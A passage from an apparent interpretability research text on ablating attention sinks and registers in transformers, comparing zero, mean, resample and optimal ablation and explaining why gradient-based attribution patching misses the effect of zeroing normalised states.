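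The published test clamps only feed-forward units at the last token, but zeroing a sink affects the attention heads first. Clamping the heads' outputs as well would make the result harder to interpret. Without the sink, an idle head's output vector may become many times longer, and a clamp would shrink it again. The clamp would then limit the head's output as the sink did, so $R$ could be high even if the model needed the sink as a gate. Out-of-range activity may be how losing a useful sink harms the model.

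One way to avoid this problem would be to run the same test after deleting the sink from the softmax, which also removes the gate but leaves no zeroed state. If clamping undid much more of the damage from zeroing than from deletion, that would suggest the zeroed state itself was causing harm.

### Interactions with the rest of the model

Even when the replacement comes from a real input, the measured effect isn't due to the replaced component alone. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show this in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* by comparing two ways of patching the same component.

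Let $Y(a)$ be the model's score on input $a$, and $Y(a,M(a'))$ its score on $a$ when component $M$ has the activation it would have on another input, $a'$. The usual experiment measures $Y(a)-Y(a,M(a'))$. The reverse experiment runs the model on $a'$, inserts the component's activation from $a$, and measures $Y(a',M(a))-Y(a')$. If the component's contribution were simply added to everything else, the two results would be equal. They actually differ by an interaction term:

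$$\mathrm{INT}=Y(a)-Y(a',M(a))-Y(a,M(a'))+Y(a').$$

The interaction term can be large. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right name, one attention head has an effect of 2.575 in the reverse experiment but only 0.294 in the usual one, so the interaction is −2.281. The usual experiment understates what the head can do because other parts of the model already support the right answer.

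Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive what determines the size of the interaction:

$$\mathrm{INT}=\delta_M^\top\,\bar H\,\delta_B.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the later computation. The upper bound on the interaction therefore grows with the distance between the original and patched activations, and the interaction is zero if the later computation is a linear map plus a constant. In six heads of GPT-2 small, gradually moving the patched activation away from the original made the interaction grow roughly in proportion to the distance.

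The choice of the second input therefore matters. On the verb task, where the two prompts differ by one word, the two experiments ranked attention heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the name task, with less similar prompts, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use interactions to find heads that back one another up or that matter only in combination, rather than treating interactions as errors to remove.

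If every text given to a language model opens with the same token, the formula gives an interaction of zero, because the sink's state is the same on both inputs and $\delta_M=0$. The formula doesn't cover zeroing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that mean ablation has no interaction term in their sense, because no input produces the average activation, and the same reasoning applies to zeros. But when the sink's state is constant, zeroing makes the same change in every text, so any variation in damage between texts must come from how the rest of the model responds. Reporting the damage for each text would show this variation, which is lost in an average.

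Another part of their analysis does apply to zeroing, because it uses only arithmetic to split up the effect of replacing several components at once. The joint effect is the sum of the separate effects plus an interaction term for every pair and larger group of components. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowers the score on the name task by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads thought to perform the task lowers it by 4.75. The other heads evidently lower the score further once those 26 have lost their normal input.

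By the same arithmetic, interactions between the registers of the small DINOv3 account for 29.6 of the 36.6 points it loses when all four are zeroed. Ten more runs, zeroing each of the six pairs and four triples, would help to explain these interactions. If a single intact register can take over for the others, the damage should stay small until the last one is zeroed. If the damage instead grows steadily faster from the second register onwards, that would fit strange states reinforcing each other.

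## Why gradient estimates disagree with ablating a sink

Researchers can ablate four registers in every combination, but most models have far too many components to ablate them all. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla computes 2.7 billion neuron activations. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect of each ablation from a gradient and run the real ablation only on the components with the largest estimates. For an attention sink, the estimate can be near zero even if zeroing the sink's state would ruin the model. The gradient could be a poor estimate of the ablation's effect, or zero could be a poor replacement value, and these possibilities need separate evidence.

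### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation $a$ with $r$ as

$$\hat\Delta(r)=(r-a)\cdot\nabla_a L(a).$$

The gradient $\nabla_a L(a)$ gives the rate at which the output $L$ changes as each coordinate of $a$ moves from its actual value. Multiplying it by $r-a$ gives the amount $L$ would change if it kept changing at that rate all the way to $r$. Estimating this for every component on a pair of prompts takes two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

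In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) ranked components by the size of this estimate, then patched the highest-ranked ones to measure their actual effects. This check catches estimates that are too high, but a component whose estimate is far too low stays at the bottom of the list and goes untested. A sink would go untested for the same reason if its gradient estimate were far too low.

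Researchers can also score the estimates against measured effects. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) averaged the error over the five components with the largest measured effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of measured effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, this error was 19.8% on a name-completion task and 53.2% on factual prompts. The score assumes the measured effects are the right answer, so it can't show whether the ablation was a sensible choice.

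### Why a zeroed state gets an estimate of zero

RMSNorm discards the length of its input, so $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(sa)=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(a)$ for any positive $s$. Differentiating both sides at $s=1$ gives

$$J(a)\,a=0,$$

where $J(a)$ is the matrix of RMSNorm's derivatives at $a$. If the rest of the network sees $a$ only after normalisation, then $a\cdot\nabla_a L=0$ for every output $L$. The estimate for zero ablation is $-a\cdot\nabla_a L$, so it is zero too, however much the network depends on the token.

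In practice RMSNorm adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the mean square $m$ of the entries, to avoid dividing by zero. The derivative along $a$ is then $\varepsilon/(m+\varepsilon)$ times the normalised state. In the earlier example, where the sink state has 4,096 entries and a length of 3,000, a typical $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001 makes this factor about five billionths. LayerNorm behaves in the same way. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove in *LibraGrad* that, without the learned scale and shift, LayerNorm's derivative along its own input goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

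The gradient's accuracy depends heavily on the replacement, as a state with two entries shows. Let $a=(1000,1)$, a massive value next to an ordinary one. RMSNorm turns it into (1.414, 0.001414). Replacing $a$ with (0, 0) lowers the first normalised coordinate from 1.414 to 0, but the gradient predicts no change. Replacing $a$ with (1050, 1) changes the second normalised coordinate by −0.0000673, and the gradient predicts −0.0000707, an error of 5%. The largest massive value in LLaMA2-7B varies between texts by about as much as this second replacement changes the first entry of $a$.

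| Replacement | Normalised coordinate | Actual change | Gradient estimate | Estimate with fixed denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | first | −1.414 | 0 | −1.414 |
| (0, 1) | second | +1.413 | +0.0014 | 0 |
| (1050, 1) | second | −0.0000673 | −0.0000707 | 0 |
| (1050, 1) | first | +0.00000007 | +0.00000007 | +0.0707 |

The replacement (0, 1) imitates Sun and colleagues' edit, which zeroed only the massive values. The gradient estimate of the change has the right direction but is about a thousand times too small.

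The last column uses the fix Mehri and colleagues propose for LayerNorm, applied to RMSNorm. The fix treats the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient, which makes the estimate for (0, 0) exact. But for (1050, 1) it predicts a change of 0.0707 in a coordinate that hardly moves, which is about a million times too large. So a gradient adjusted to match zero ablation can fail on the small replacements that the ordinary gradient handles well.

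The remedy did help Mehri and colleagues in their own task of ranking image patches by importance and then hiding the highest-ranked ones. Multiplying an input by its gradient gives, apart from the sign, the attribution-patching estimate of the effect of setting that input to zero. On a measure of how quickly accuracy falls, averaged over seven vision models, a random ranking scored 25.4, ranking by this product scored 30.7, and ranking by the same product with corrected gradients scored 45.1. In tests of a related method on one of the models, the correction to LayerNorm mattered more than those to attention or the activation functions.

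### Residual connections make the zero approximate

The residual connection also carries a token's state past the normalisation without changing its length. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) splits the returning gradient into two terms. One comes back through the residual connection unchanged, and the other comes back through the block and has passed through RMSNorm.

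Let $u$ be the next block's update. Scaling $a$ by $s$ leaves $u$ the same, since the block reads only the normalised state, so the following block reads $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(sa+u)$. At $s=1$ this changes at the rate

$$J(a+u)\,a=-J(a+u)\,u,$$

because $J(a+u)(a+u)=0$. The gradient can therefore detect only a shift in the balance between the old state and the update. In the middle layers, a sink's updates are tiny compared with its massive activations, so the estimate should be close to zero. An ordinary token receives updates that are large relative to its state, and the gradient misses less.

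Suppose that the next block adds (0, 2) to the state (1000, 1). According to the gradient, zeroing the original state should lower the first normalised coordinate of the sum by 0.0000085. If the block adds nothing to a zeroed state, as is the case for a feed-forward block without biases, the coordinate actually falls by 1.414 again.

The estimate could be much larger near the output, where a few late blocks cancel the massive values. There, $u$ is about as long as $a$ and points in the opposite direction, so a small change in $a$ leaves a remainder that dominates their short sum. The gradient would then reflect the harm from imperfect cancellation rather than the effect of removing the massive values before those blocks run.

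### Following the path to zero

Along the line from $a$ to zero, the output of RMSNorm is constant until just before the end, then falls to zero. The gradient at $a$ correctly predicts the output everywhere on the flat part. Halving the state, for example, does not change the next block's input. The obvious improvement would be to use more points along the line.

Integrated gradients does this by averaging the gradient over the path from a baseline to the actual activation. With zero as the baseline,

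$$\mathrm{IG}(a)=a\odot\int_0^1\nabla L(\alpha a)\,d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The entries of the exact integral add up to $L(a)-L(0)$. In practice researchers replace the integral with a sum over a fixed number of points, often about 50.

For $a=(1000,1)$ and $\varepsilon=0.00001$, the normalised state reaches 71% of its final length by $\alpha=0.0000045$. Unless one of fifty evenly spaced points is at zero, they all miss this stretch, and the estimated change in the first coordinate is practically 0. The slope at zero is about 316,000, so a point there contributes roughly 6,300 to an estimate that should be 1.414.

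Mehri and colleagues prove that on LayerNorm such instability is unavoidable for any fixed number of steps. In their seven vision models, the integrated gradients scores differed from the output they should have summed to by 6.2 on average, only modestly better than the 8.3 for input times gradient. These figures come from whole networks, so other steep stretches of the path may also contribute to the error. The proof applies directly to a zeroed sink, because the ablation sets the input of a normalisation step to exactly zero.

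Zhang and Wang instead correct the estimate with second derivatives. Writing $\delta=r-a$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives at $a$, they split the error into

$$\Delta(r)-\hat\Delta(r)=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta+\Phi(\delta).$$

The first term requires only the product $H\delta$, which takes one more backward pass to compute, and $\Phi$ contains all higher-order terms. A multi-step version divides the path into equal parts and applies the correction at the start of each.

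The correction cannot help when the network uses a state only after normalisation. The output is flat along $a$, so $\delta^\top H\delta$ is zero when $\delta=-a$. Adding steps doesn't change this, because each step starts where the output is flat. The correction's error bound also assumes that the network is smooth along the whole path. But the path ends at a zeroed state, which has zero variance, and Zhang and Wang mention that normalisation is smooth only away from such inputs.

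The correction increases the estimate when only the massive value is set to zero. For the replacement (0, 1), the correction doubles the estimated change in the second coordinate from 0.0014 to 0.0028, and five steps raise the estimate to 0.019, but the actual change is 1.413.

Zhang and Wang also provide a warning signal, which compares the correction with the original estimate:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

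In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on the score flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. The score is undefined (zero divided by zero) for a state seen only through normalisation. In the example with the added (0, 2), the score for the first coordinate is about 1.3, well above the threshold, yet the correction changes the estimate only from −0.0000085 to −0.00002. For a sink, the score may therefore be more useful as a reason to run the real ablation than as a guide to when the correction will work.

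### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If normalisation causes the mismatch, removing it should reduce the mismatch, but one experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the standard deviation in each of GPT-2's LayerNorms with a fixed number. They converted one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tuned the model after each change. The final GPT-2 Small had a loss of 3.08 on web text, compared with 3.01 for a model fine-tuned for just as long with its LayerNorms in place.

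They then patched the residual stream of both models on 480 prompts from a name-completion task and compared the measured effects with the gradient estimates. The estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, in units of the normalised score difference between the two names, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

This contradicts the common belief that LayerNorm is the main obstacle to attribution patching, but it is consistent with the derivation above. The replacement states came from similar prompts with the names in a different order. Such a replacement changes a state's direction somewhat and probably leaves its length about the same, so $r-a$ doesn't point along $a$. LayerNorm's insensitivity to changes along $a$ therefore hardly matters here.

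Using the same models, Baroni and colleagues also subtracted each attention head's output from the final state and measured the change in the score of the correct next token. A common shortcut estimates this change by keeping LayerNorm's denominator fixed. Its error in the original GPT-2 Small was 49% of the average effect. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero because the last step is then linear. Normalisation can therefore cause large errors when researchers remove a component, even if it causes few when they swap states between similar prompts.

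Also, these heads contribute only part of the final state. Keeping the denominator fixed gives the exact answer when the whole state goes to zero, as in the example above, but not when one head's contribution disappears and the rest remains.

### Errors that remain with other replacements

Using a replacement the model normally produces avoids the worst case, in which the path ends at zero, but other errors remain. Kramár and colleagues considered only replacements taken from another prompt and still found two kinds of component whose effects attribution patching badly underestimates.

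One kind of disagreement involves saturated attention. If only one token's score changes, the softmax weight on that token follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat when the weight is close to 0 or 1. If a head gives the sink a weight of 0.99 and a replacement lowers the sink's score by 5, the actual weight falls to 0.40, but the gradient estimate is 0.94.

Replacing the sink's own key with a typical one shouldn't cause this error, since a sink's keys are nearly the same in every text, but replacing another token's query can. For example, the head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes attends to the opening token the rest of the time. Inserting a query from a prompt with an apostrophe would activate the head, but a gradient computed while the head is idle would barely reflect this. Gradient estimates can thus miss how a model uses its sink as a gate, even when every replacement comes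 from a real input.

AtP\*, the improved method of Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the attention weights with the new query or key and uses the gradient only for later steps. In Pythia-12B, this removed most of the severe underestimates among attention components. It would not by itself fix the estimate for a zeroed hidden state, because the normalisation comes before the keys and queries. One could extend AtP\* by computing the normalised state, key, value and attention weights exactly, and starting the linear estimate at the heads' outputs. However, removing the sink may change those outputs so much that a linear estimate of the later layers would still be poor.

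Cancellation causes the other kind of underestimate. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.01. AtP\* repeats the calculation while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, then averages the absolute values of the results, so that an accidental cancellation is less likely to hide a component. One of the components it recovered this way had a direct effect 12.2 times its total effect.

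Zhang and Wang compared zero with values from other prompts. These are the median errors, as a percentage of the measured effect, before and after their correction:

| Model and task | Zero | Zero, corrected | Other prompt | Other prompt, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 13.2 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 9.4 | 4.7 | 13.3 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 19.2 | 4.1 | 17.0 | 3.5 |

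Zero is clearly the harder target for gradient estimates only in GPT-2, and in Pythia it is the easier one. This comparison appears to cover attention heads, so it may not be evidence against the normalisation account. Zeroing a head's output removes only one of the terms that add up to the token's state. The derivation predicts a failure only when the entire state, or nearly all of its length, goes to zero. A sink's massive activations make up almost all of the state, but a head's output rarely does.

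Gradient estimates are much less accurate for whole residual-stream states than for attention heads, even when the replacement comes from a real input. When Zhang and Wang replaced the fourth token of each prompt with a random one and patched the resulting states, the median error for the residual stream was 42.1% in GPT-2 Small and 45.4% in Pythia-410M, compared with 5.1% and 4.1% for attention heads. The correction reduced the residual-stream errors to about 14%, which indicates that much of the error came from curvature along the path.

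They trace this curvature to the network's response as a whole. For neurons, the curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function at the patched neuron, and the two were almost uncorrelated. The correction can also overshoot. On the name task in Pythia-410M, a single step raised the error for the five most important heads from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps reduced it to 18.0%.

Neither study used means as replacements. Massive activations are usually so close to their mean that both the measured effect of replacing them with it and the estimate should be near zero. Saturation and curvature could still matter for register states, which vary more between images. Attribution patching also estimates one replacement at a time, so adding up the estimates ignores interactions between components.

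### Large gradients at the sink's value

A sink's gradient is large in some parts of the network. Chen and colleagues measured the gradient of the training loss at the normalised input to attention. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens, both in the Qwen, Llama and GLM models they examined and in smaller models they trained themselves.

Most of this gradient arrives through the sink's value vector. If $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$, the gradient at the value of token $s$ is

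$$\nabla_{v_s}L=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t.$$

The attention weights that carry a sink's value to later tokens also carry those tokens' gradients back to that value. Thousands of tokens may contribute, so their gradients can add up to a large total. The sink's key accumulates less gradient, and the first token's query receives none because that token can attend only to itself.

RMSNorm then shrinks the sink's gradient as it passes back to the hidden state. Ignoring the learned scale, RMSNorm multiplies the gradient by at most $1/\sqrt{m+\varepsilon}$. In the example with 4,096 entries, this limit is about 0.02 for the sink and 5 for an ordinary token with entries around 0.2. The sink can therefore look extremely sensitive at its value vector but insensitive at its hidden state.

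The gradient estimate should be much more accurate when an experiment zeroes only the sink's value, as Cunningham and Cirone did. This edit comes after normalisation, and a head's output is linear in the value as long as the attention weights stay fixed, so the gradient is exact for that step and errors arise only in later computation. But the sink's key stays in place, so the estimate doesn't include the effect of losing the gate.

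Chen and colleagues argue that the shrinking gradient, which makes gradient estimates miss the effect of zeroing a sink, is also why massive activations develop during training. They trained a model in which short value vectors, which sinks usually have, pass back less gradient. In a model with 300 million parameters, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The massive activations became much smaller, while the attention sinks remained. The same happened in a control that altered only the backward pass and left the value vectors unchanged.

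Averaging over texts could also make a sink's effect look small. When every text opens with the same token, the sink's state is the same in every text, and training has helped to set it. Near a minimum of the average loss, small changes to that state have little average effect, but a large change can still raise the loss severely. The large gradients that Chen and colleagues measured suggest that models don't fully reach this minimum. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates for individual prompts, which prevents opposite signs from cancelling.

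### A bad estimate or a bad target

Zeroing a hidden state has a real effect, and the gradient estimate captures almost none of it. The estimate would be just as poor if zero were the ideal replacement, so its failure is not evidence against zero ablation.

The objection that the network doesn't normally produce a zero state needs a separate argument. Taking the replacement $r$ from the mean or from another input usually makes the gradient estimate more accurate for a sink, but partly because this replacement hardly changes the state, so predicting no effect would also be nearly right.

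An estimate near zero for $r=0$ also does not show that a token's content is unimportant. It may agree with the result of mean ablation, but only by coincidence. The derivation gives zero for any state that affects the rest of the network only through normalisation, including one whose direction identifies the object in a photograph. To estimate a content effect, a researcher has to set $r$ to the mean or to another input's state and compare the result with the matching ablation.

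### Testing the account on sinks

None of these studies reports how well attribution patching predicts the effect of ablating a sink token. Kramár and colleagues, Zhang and Wang, and Baroni and colleagues worked with language models but did not score sinks separately. When both prompts in a pair open with the same token, the estimate and the measured effect for that token are both zero, so they always agree. Mehri and colleagues scored image patches in general, and Chen and colleagues measured gradients without comparing them with ablations. The normalisation explanation therefore rests on the derivation and on indirect evidence.

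Registers would be a good test of this account, because their states can differ between images and researchers have already measured the effects of zeroing, averaging and shuffling them. The test would have to use the classifier's loss, since accuracy has no useful gradient, and change the registers in one layer at a time. If the account is right, the ordinary gradient should predict the effects of averaging and shuffling fairly well but miss most of the effect of zeroing. Keeping the normalisation denominators fixed should improve the estimate for zeroing and worsen the other two. The same comparison would work for the visual sinks of multimodal models, whose states also depend on the image.

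Versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm could provide a further check, because they don't divide by the length of the state. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's state reaches a length of about 3,600 in the original model but only 300 to 500 in the converted one. Baroni and colleagues still found a sink in 45.3% of heads after the conversion, compared with 55.3% before. Zeroing the first token's state in both models would show whether the gradient predicts the damage better without that division.

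## Arguments for replacing a sink with values the model normally produces

The right replacement depends on what the experiment is meant to measure, so gradients can't determine it. Many researchers recommend values that the model normally produces, such as a mean or the state from another input. For sinks, using these values can reverse the result.

### Content and presence effects compared

For language models, the split into content and presence effects applies to the loss, measured in nats. Zeroing the massive activations of LLaMA2-13B raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, so the loss rose by $\ln(5{,}729/4.88)=7.07$ nats. Setting them to their means left perplexity at 4.88, so the content effect is at most about 0.002 nats, the largest change that rounding could hide. The rest of the 7.07-nat increase is a presence effect.

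The same arithmetic applies to the other experiments. The figures in the rows for vision and multimodal models are points of accuracy or benchmark score.

| Model and target | Typical replacement | Removal | Total | Content | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (small), registers | mean | zero | 36.6 points | −0.1 | 36.7 |
| DINOv3 (small), class token | mean | zero | 61.9 points | 61.9 | 0.0 |
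| LLaVA-1.5-7B, image tokens in layers 1–2 | attention merged onto one token | masking | 4.54 points | −0.03 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA2-13B, massive activations | mean | zero | 7.07 nats | 0.00 | 7.07 |
| Gemma-3-4B without its opening token, massive activations | mean | zero | 3.45 nats | 0.06 | 3.39 |
| OPT-6.7B, massive activations | mean | zero | 0.00 nats | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-13B, first four tokens | newlines | eviction | 6.86 nats | 0.04 | 6.83 |

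(Rounding explains why the last row doesn't quite add up.)

The class token shows the opposite pattern to the registers, but it was bound to show a content effect because the classifier reads it directly. OPT-6.7B shows neither effect. The presence effects in the table aren't all the same quantity, because zeroing leaves a token's term in the softmax while eviction and masking remove it.

The content effect also depends slightly on which typical state the researcher picks. In the small DINOv2 with registers, it is 0.3 points with means and −0.5 with shuffled registers, though neither is clearly different from zero. Estimating the means takes few photographs. When Parodi and colleagues used as few as 100 instead of 5,000, accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points.

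### Two causes of the same presence effect

A large presence effect can mean that the network used a constant and lost it, or that the zeros created a novel state which later layers mishandled. Two tiny made-up networks show how hard these are to tell apart. In both, a component outputs $a=1$ on every input:

$$\text{A:}\quad y=x+5a,\qquad\qquad \text{B:}\quad y=x+5-5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a).$$

Both networks output $x+5$ on every real input. Setting $a$ to its mean changes neither output, while setting it to zero lowers both by 5. In network A, the output drops because the component supplies the 5. In network B, a fixed bias elsewhere supplies the 5, and the output drops because setting $a$ to zero activates a unit that is inactive on every real input.

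The two formulas give the same output for any $a$ between 0 and 1, so even shrinking the value gradually wouldn't distinguish them. A researcher would have to look at the later computation, where B has a ReLU unit that A lacks. Holding that unit at its usual value of 0 undoes the damage in B. The clamping test for hidden pathways relies on the same idea.

LLaMA2-13B's 7.07 nats and DINOv3's 36.7 points could come from either cause or both. Subtracting the effect of mean ablation from that of zero ablation can't separate the two causes, because mean ablation avoids both.

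### The case against zero

The worry about unfamiliar states first arose in studies that hide some of a model's input pixels or words and measure how much worse it performs, to find out which ones matter. Hiding part of an input can create one that the model never saw in training, so the measured drop may reflect how the model behaves on impossible inputs. Li and Janson summarise this objection from the literature, which includes a 2021 paper by Hase, Xie and Bansal. One remedy is to replace the hidden part with values that fit the rest of the input, for example by predicting a hidden pixel from the pixels around it.

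This remedy doesn't work well for activations. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any one neuron. A replacement consistent with the other neurons would therefore be nearly the original value, and would ablate almost nothing. For the same reason, almost every intervention, including mean and resample ablation, produces a combination of activations that the model never produces by itself.

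The defensible claim is therefore that normal values tend to take the model less far out of distribution than ablation does. Heimersheim and Nanda, citing Hase and colleagues, make only this comparative claim about patching from another prompt, and they consider this benefit secondary. They think the main advantage is the precision of a well-chosen prompt.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) uses the hypothesis being tested to determine which activations can be replaced. Any explanation of a network implies that certain activations could be swapped for those from other inputs without changing the network's behaviour. The researcher makes those swaps and checks whether the behaviour changes.

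One possible explanation is that DINOv3's later blocks don't use what a register holds about the particular photograph. This explanation allows registers to be exchanged between photographs, and it passes that test in the shuffling experiment. The stronger explanation, that the registers are irrelevant, allows the same exchanges and therefore also passes. Scrubbing can't distinguish between the two explanations because every exchange leaves a normal register in place.

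There is a further argument against zero, which gives a precise sense to Heimersheim and Nanda's remark that it has no special meaning. Attention weights sum to one, so adding the same vector $c$ to every token's value adds exactly $c$ to the head's output:

$$\sum_j a_{ij}(v_j+c)=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j+c.$$

Adding a constant $c$ to the values and subtracting it again in the next bias term gives a new network that computes the same function as the original. But setting the sink's value to zero in the new network has the same effect as setting it to $-c$ in the original. The two networks can therefore give very different results under zero ablation. Mean and resample ablation give the same results in both, because their replacement values also shift by $c$.

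In a trained network, the offset is less arbitrary than this. Weight decay discourages large offsets, and sinks often have short value vectors, so zero may be close to the sink's own value. The argument shows that using zero needs justification in each case, not that zero is always a bad choice.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well a model could have done without a component, and they answer with the constant that does the least damage:

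$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x,a),\,M(x)\big)\big].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, and $M(x,a)$ is its prediction when the component is fixed at $a$. $\mathcal{L}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. No formula gives $a^*$, so the researchers start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

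Zero, mean and resample ablation can't do less expected damage than $a^*$. Let $g(a)$ be the expected damage from fixing the component at $a$. Zero and the mean are both constants, and $g(a^*)$ is by definition the lowest value that any constant can reach. Resampling draws a random value $A$ from an unrelated input, so its expected damage is an average of $g$ over the values drawn, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

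$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[g(A)\big]\ \ge\ g(a^*).$$

The proof requires $A$ to be independent of the current input. Activations from a matched prompt, such as one about the Louvre in place of the Colosseum, don't meet this condition because the prompt shares most of its words with the original. They can carry useful information about the input, so substituting them could in principle do less damage than substituting the best constant.

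Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task. The last column of the table shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts.

| Replacement | Average damage | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Random other prompt | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
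| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | – |
| Best constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

Li and Janson attribute the gap between the best constant and the other constants or random prompts to spoofing, the insertion of false or conflicting information. Suppose, for example, that a component carries the information about which of two names is right, and the intact model gives that name a probability of 99%. If removing the information led the model to give each name 50%, the damage would be 0.64 nats. If the researcher instead inserts the component's activation from a random prompt, the model gives the wrong name 99% half the time, and the average damage is 2.25 nats. Both replacements remove the same information, so the extra 1.61 nats come from inserting false information.

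Even the best constant may not eliminate spoofing entirely. If every possible value of a component strongly favors one name or the other, no constant will make the model divide its probability more evenly between them.

The researchers also used optimal ablation to judge circuits, small sets of connections that are supposed to perform a task alone. A common test is to keep the circuit and ablate everything else. For circuits with 1,000 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections, replacing the rest with the best constants did 32% less damage than using values from matched prompts, 62% less than using means, and 88% less than using values from random prompts.

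Li and Janson then compared the automatic circuits with circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. Automatic circuits with fewer connections did 70–85% less damage than the hand-made ones under the other replacements. Under the best constants, automatic circuits of the same size did only 29% less damage on name completion and 42% less on a task about comparing years. They take this as a sign that the hand-made circuits were good and that spoofing had made them look bad.

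That is plausible, but the method also trains roughly 19,000 numbers on the task, which may improve a weak circuit's performance. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimised constants might activate mechanisms the model didn't previously use. They think this is unlikely on a complex task, because a model that kept many spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

### A component whose job is to be constant

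The most serious objection to replacing a component with values it normally produces is that this can't detect a useful constant. Suppose that in $y=Wx+b$, one component supplies $Wx$, with mean 0 and variance 1, and another supplies $b=10$. Zeroing the first component gives a mean squared error of 1, and zeroing the second gives 100. Replacing each with its mean still gives an error of 1 for the first but 0 for the second. Resample and optimal ablation would also make $b$ appear useless.

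More generally, suppose that the output is the sum of an activation $a$ and other terms, and that we measure squared error. With $\mu$ as the activation's mean, the damage from a constant $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert a-r\rVert^2=\mathrm{Var}(a)+\lVert\mu-r\rVert^2.$$

In this linear setting, the variance is the content effect of zeroing and $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is the presence effect. Resampling gives an expected squared error of twice the variance, because the original and the replacement both vary. The mean is the constant that minimizes this error. For the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-13B, $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is about 7,700 times the variance. A real transformer isn't linear, but the ratio shows how much a sink can differ from an ordinary component, even before accounting for any unfamiliar state that zeroing creates.

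Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same limitation in patching. Exchanging activations between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden reveals the components that distinguish them, but not a component that recognises political leaders in general, because it does the same thing in both prompts.

Defenders of normal replacements can reply that a constant carries no information about the input. Li and Janson go further. Even when they zero a component, they keep its activation at the first position, which they regard as a structural part of the architecture. They note that attention heads may read from this token when nothing else in the text stands out. Keeping it is consistent with their aim of measuring how a model uses information about its input, but it excludes the case that sink studies argue about, so their zero-ablation figures don't measure the effect of zeroing a sink.

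García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, reduce GPT-2 Small to the parts that one task requires. If zeroing a component does little harm, they delete it. If replacing it with its mean output does little harm, they delete it but store the mean as a bias. For an attention head, this replaces about 197,000 weights with 768 numbers. A null result from mean ablation therefore justifies discarding a component's computation, but not its mean output.

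The same work contains the best defence of zero ablation. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, so zeroing an output is exactly the same as removing the component, however later layers process the result. But zeroing a token's whole hidden state doesn't remove the token, so this defence doesn't apply to the registers of DINOv3.

Training with dropout could also give zero a meaning. Dropout sets random activations to zero, which teaches the later layers to treat a zero as missing information. Li and Janson expect zero ablation to measure lost information accurately in such a network. But they expect dropout to spread each task over many redundant parts, which would make the network harder to interpret. The result would also apply to the network trained with dropout instead of the original.

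### When the average is not a normal state

Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest, and the next layer uses only the absolute value. The mean is 0, which the component never outputs. Mean ablation therefore changes the absolute value from 1 to 0 on every input, while resampling leaves it at 1. The damage from mean ablation would look like a content effect, even though only the sign varies between inputs and the sign has no effect on the next layer.

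With optimal ablation, the constant would be +1 or −1 and the measured damage would be zero. Li and Janson warn that in a strongly nonlinear network the mean can be an arbitrarily poor constant. They also suggest allowing several constants and using the one that does the least damage on each input. If a few constants are enough, the component probably just sorts inputs into a few classes.

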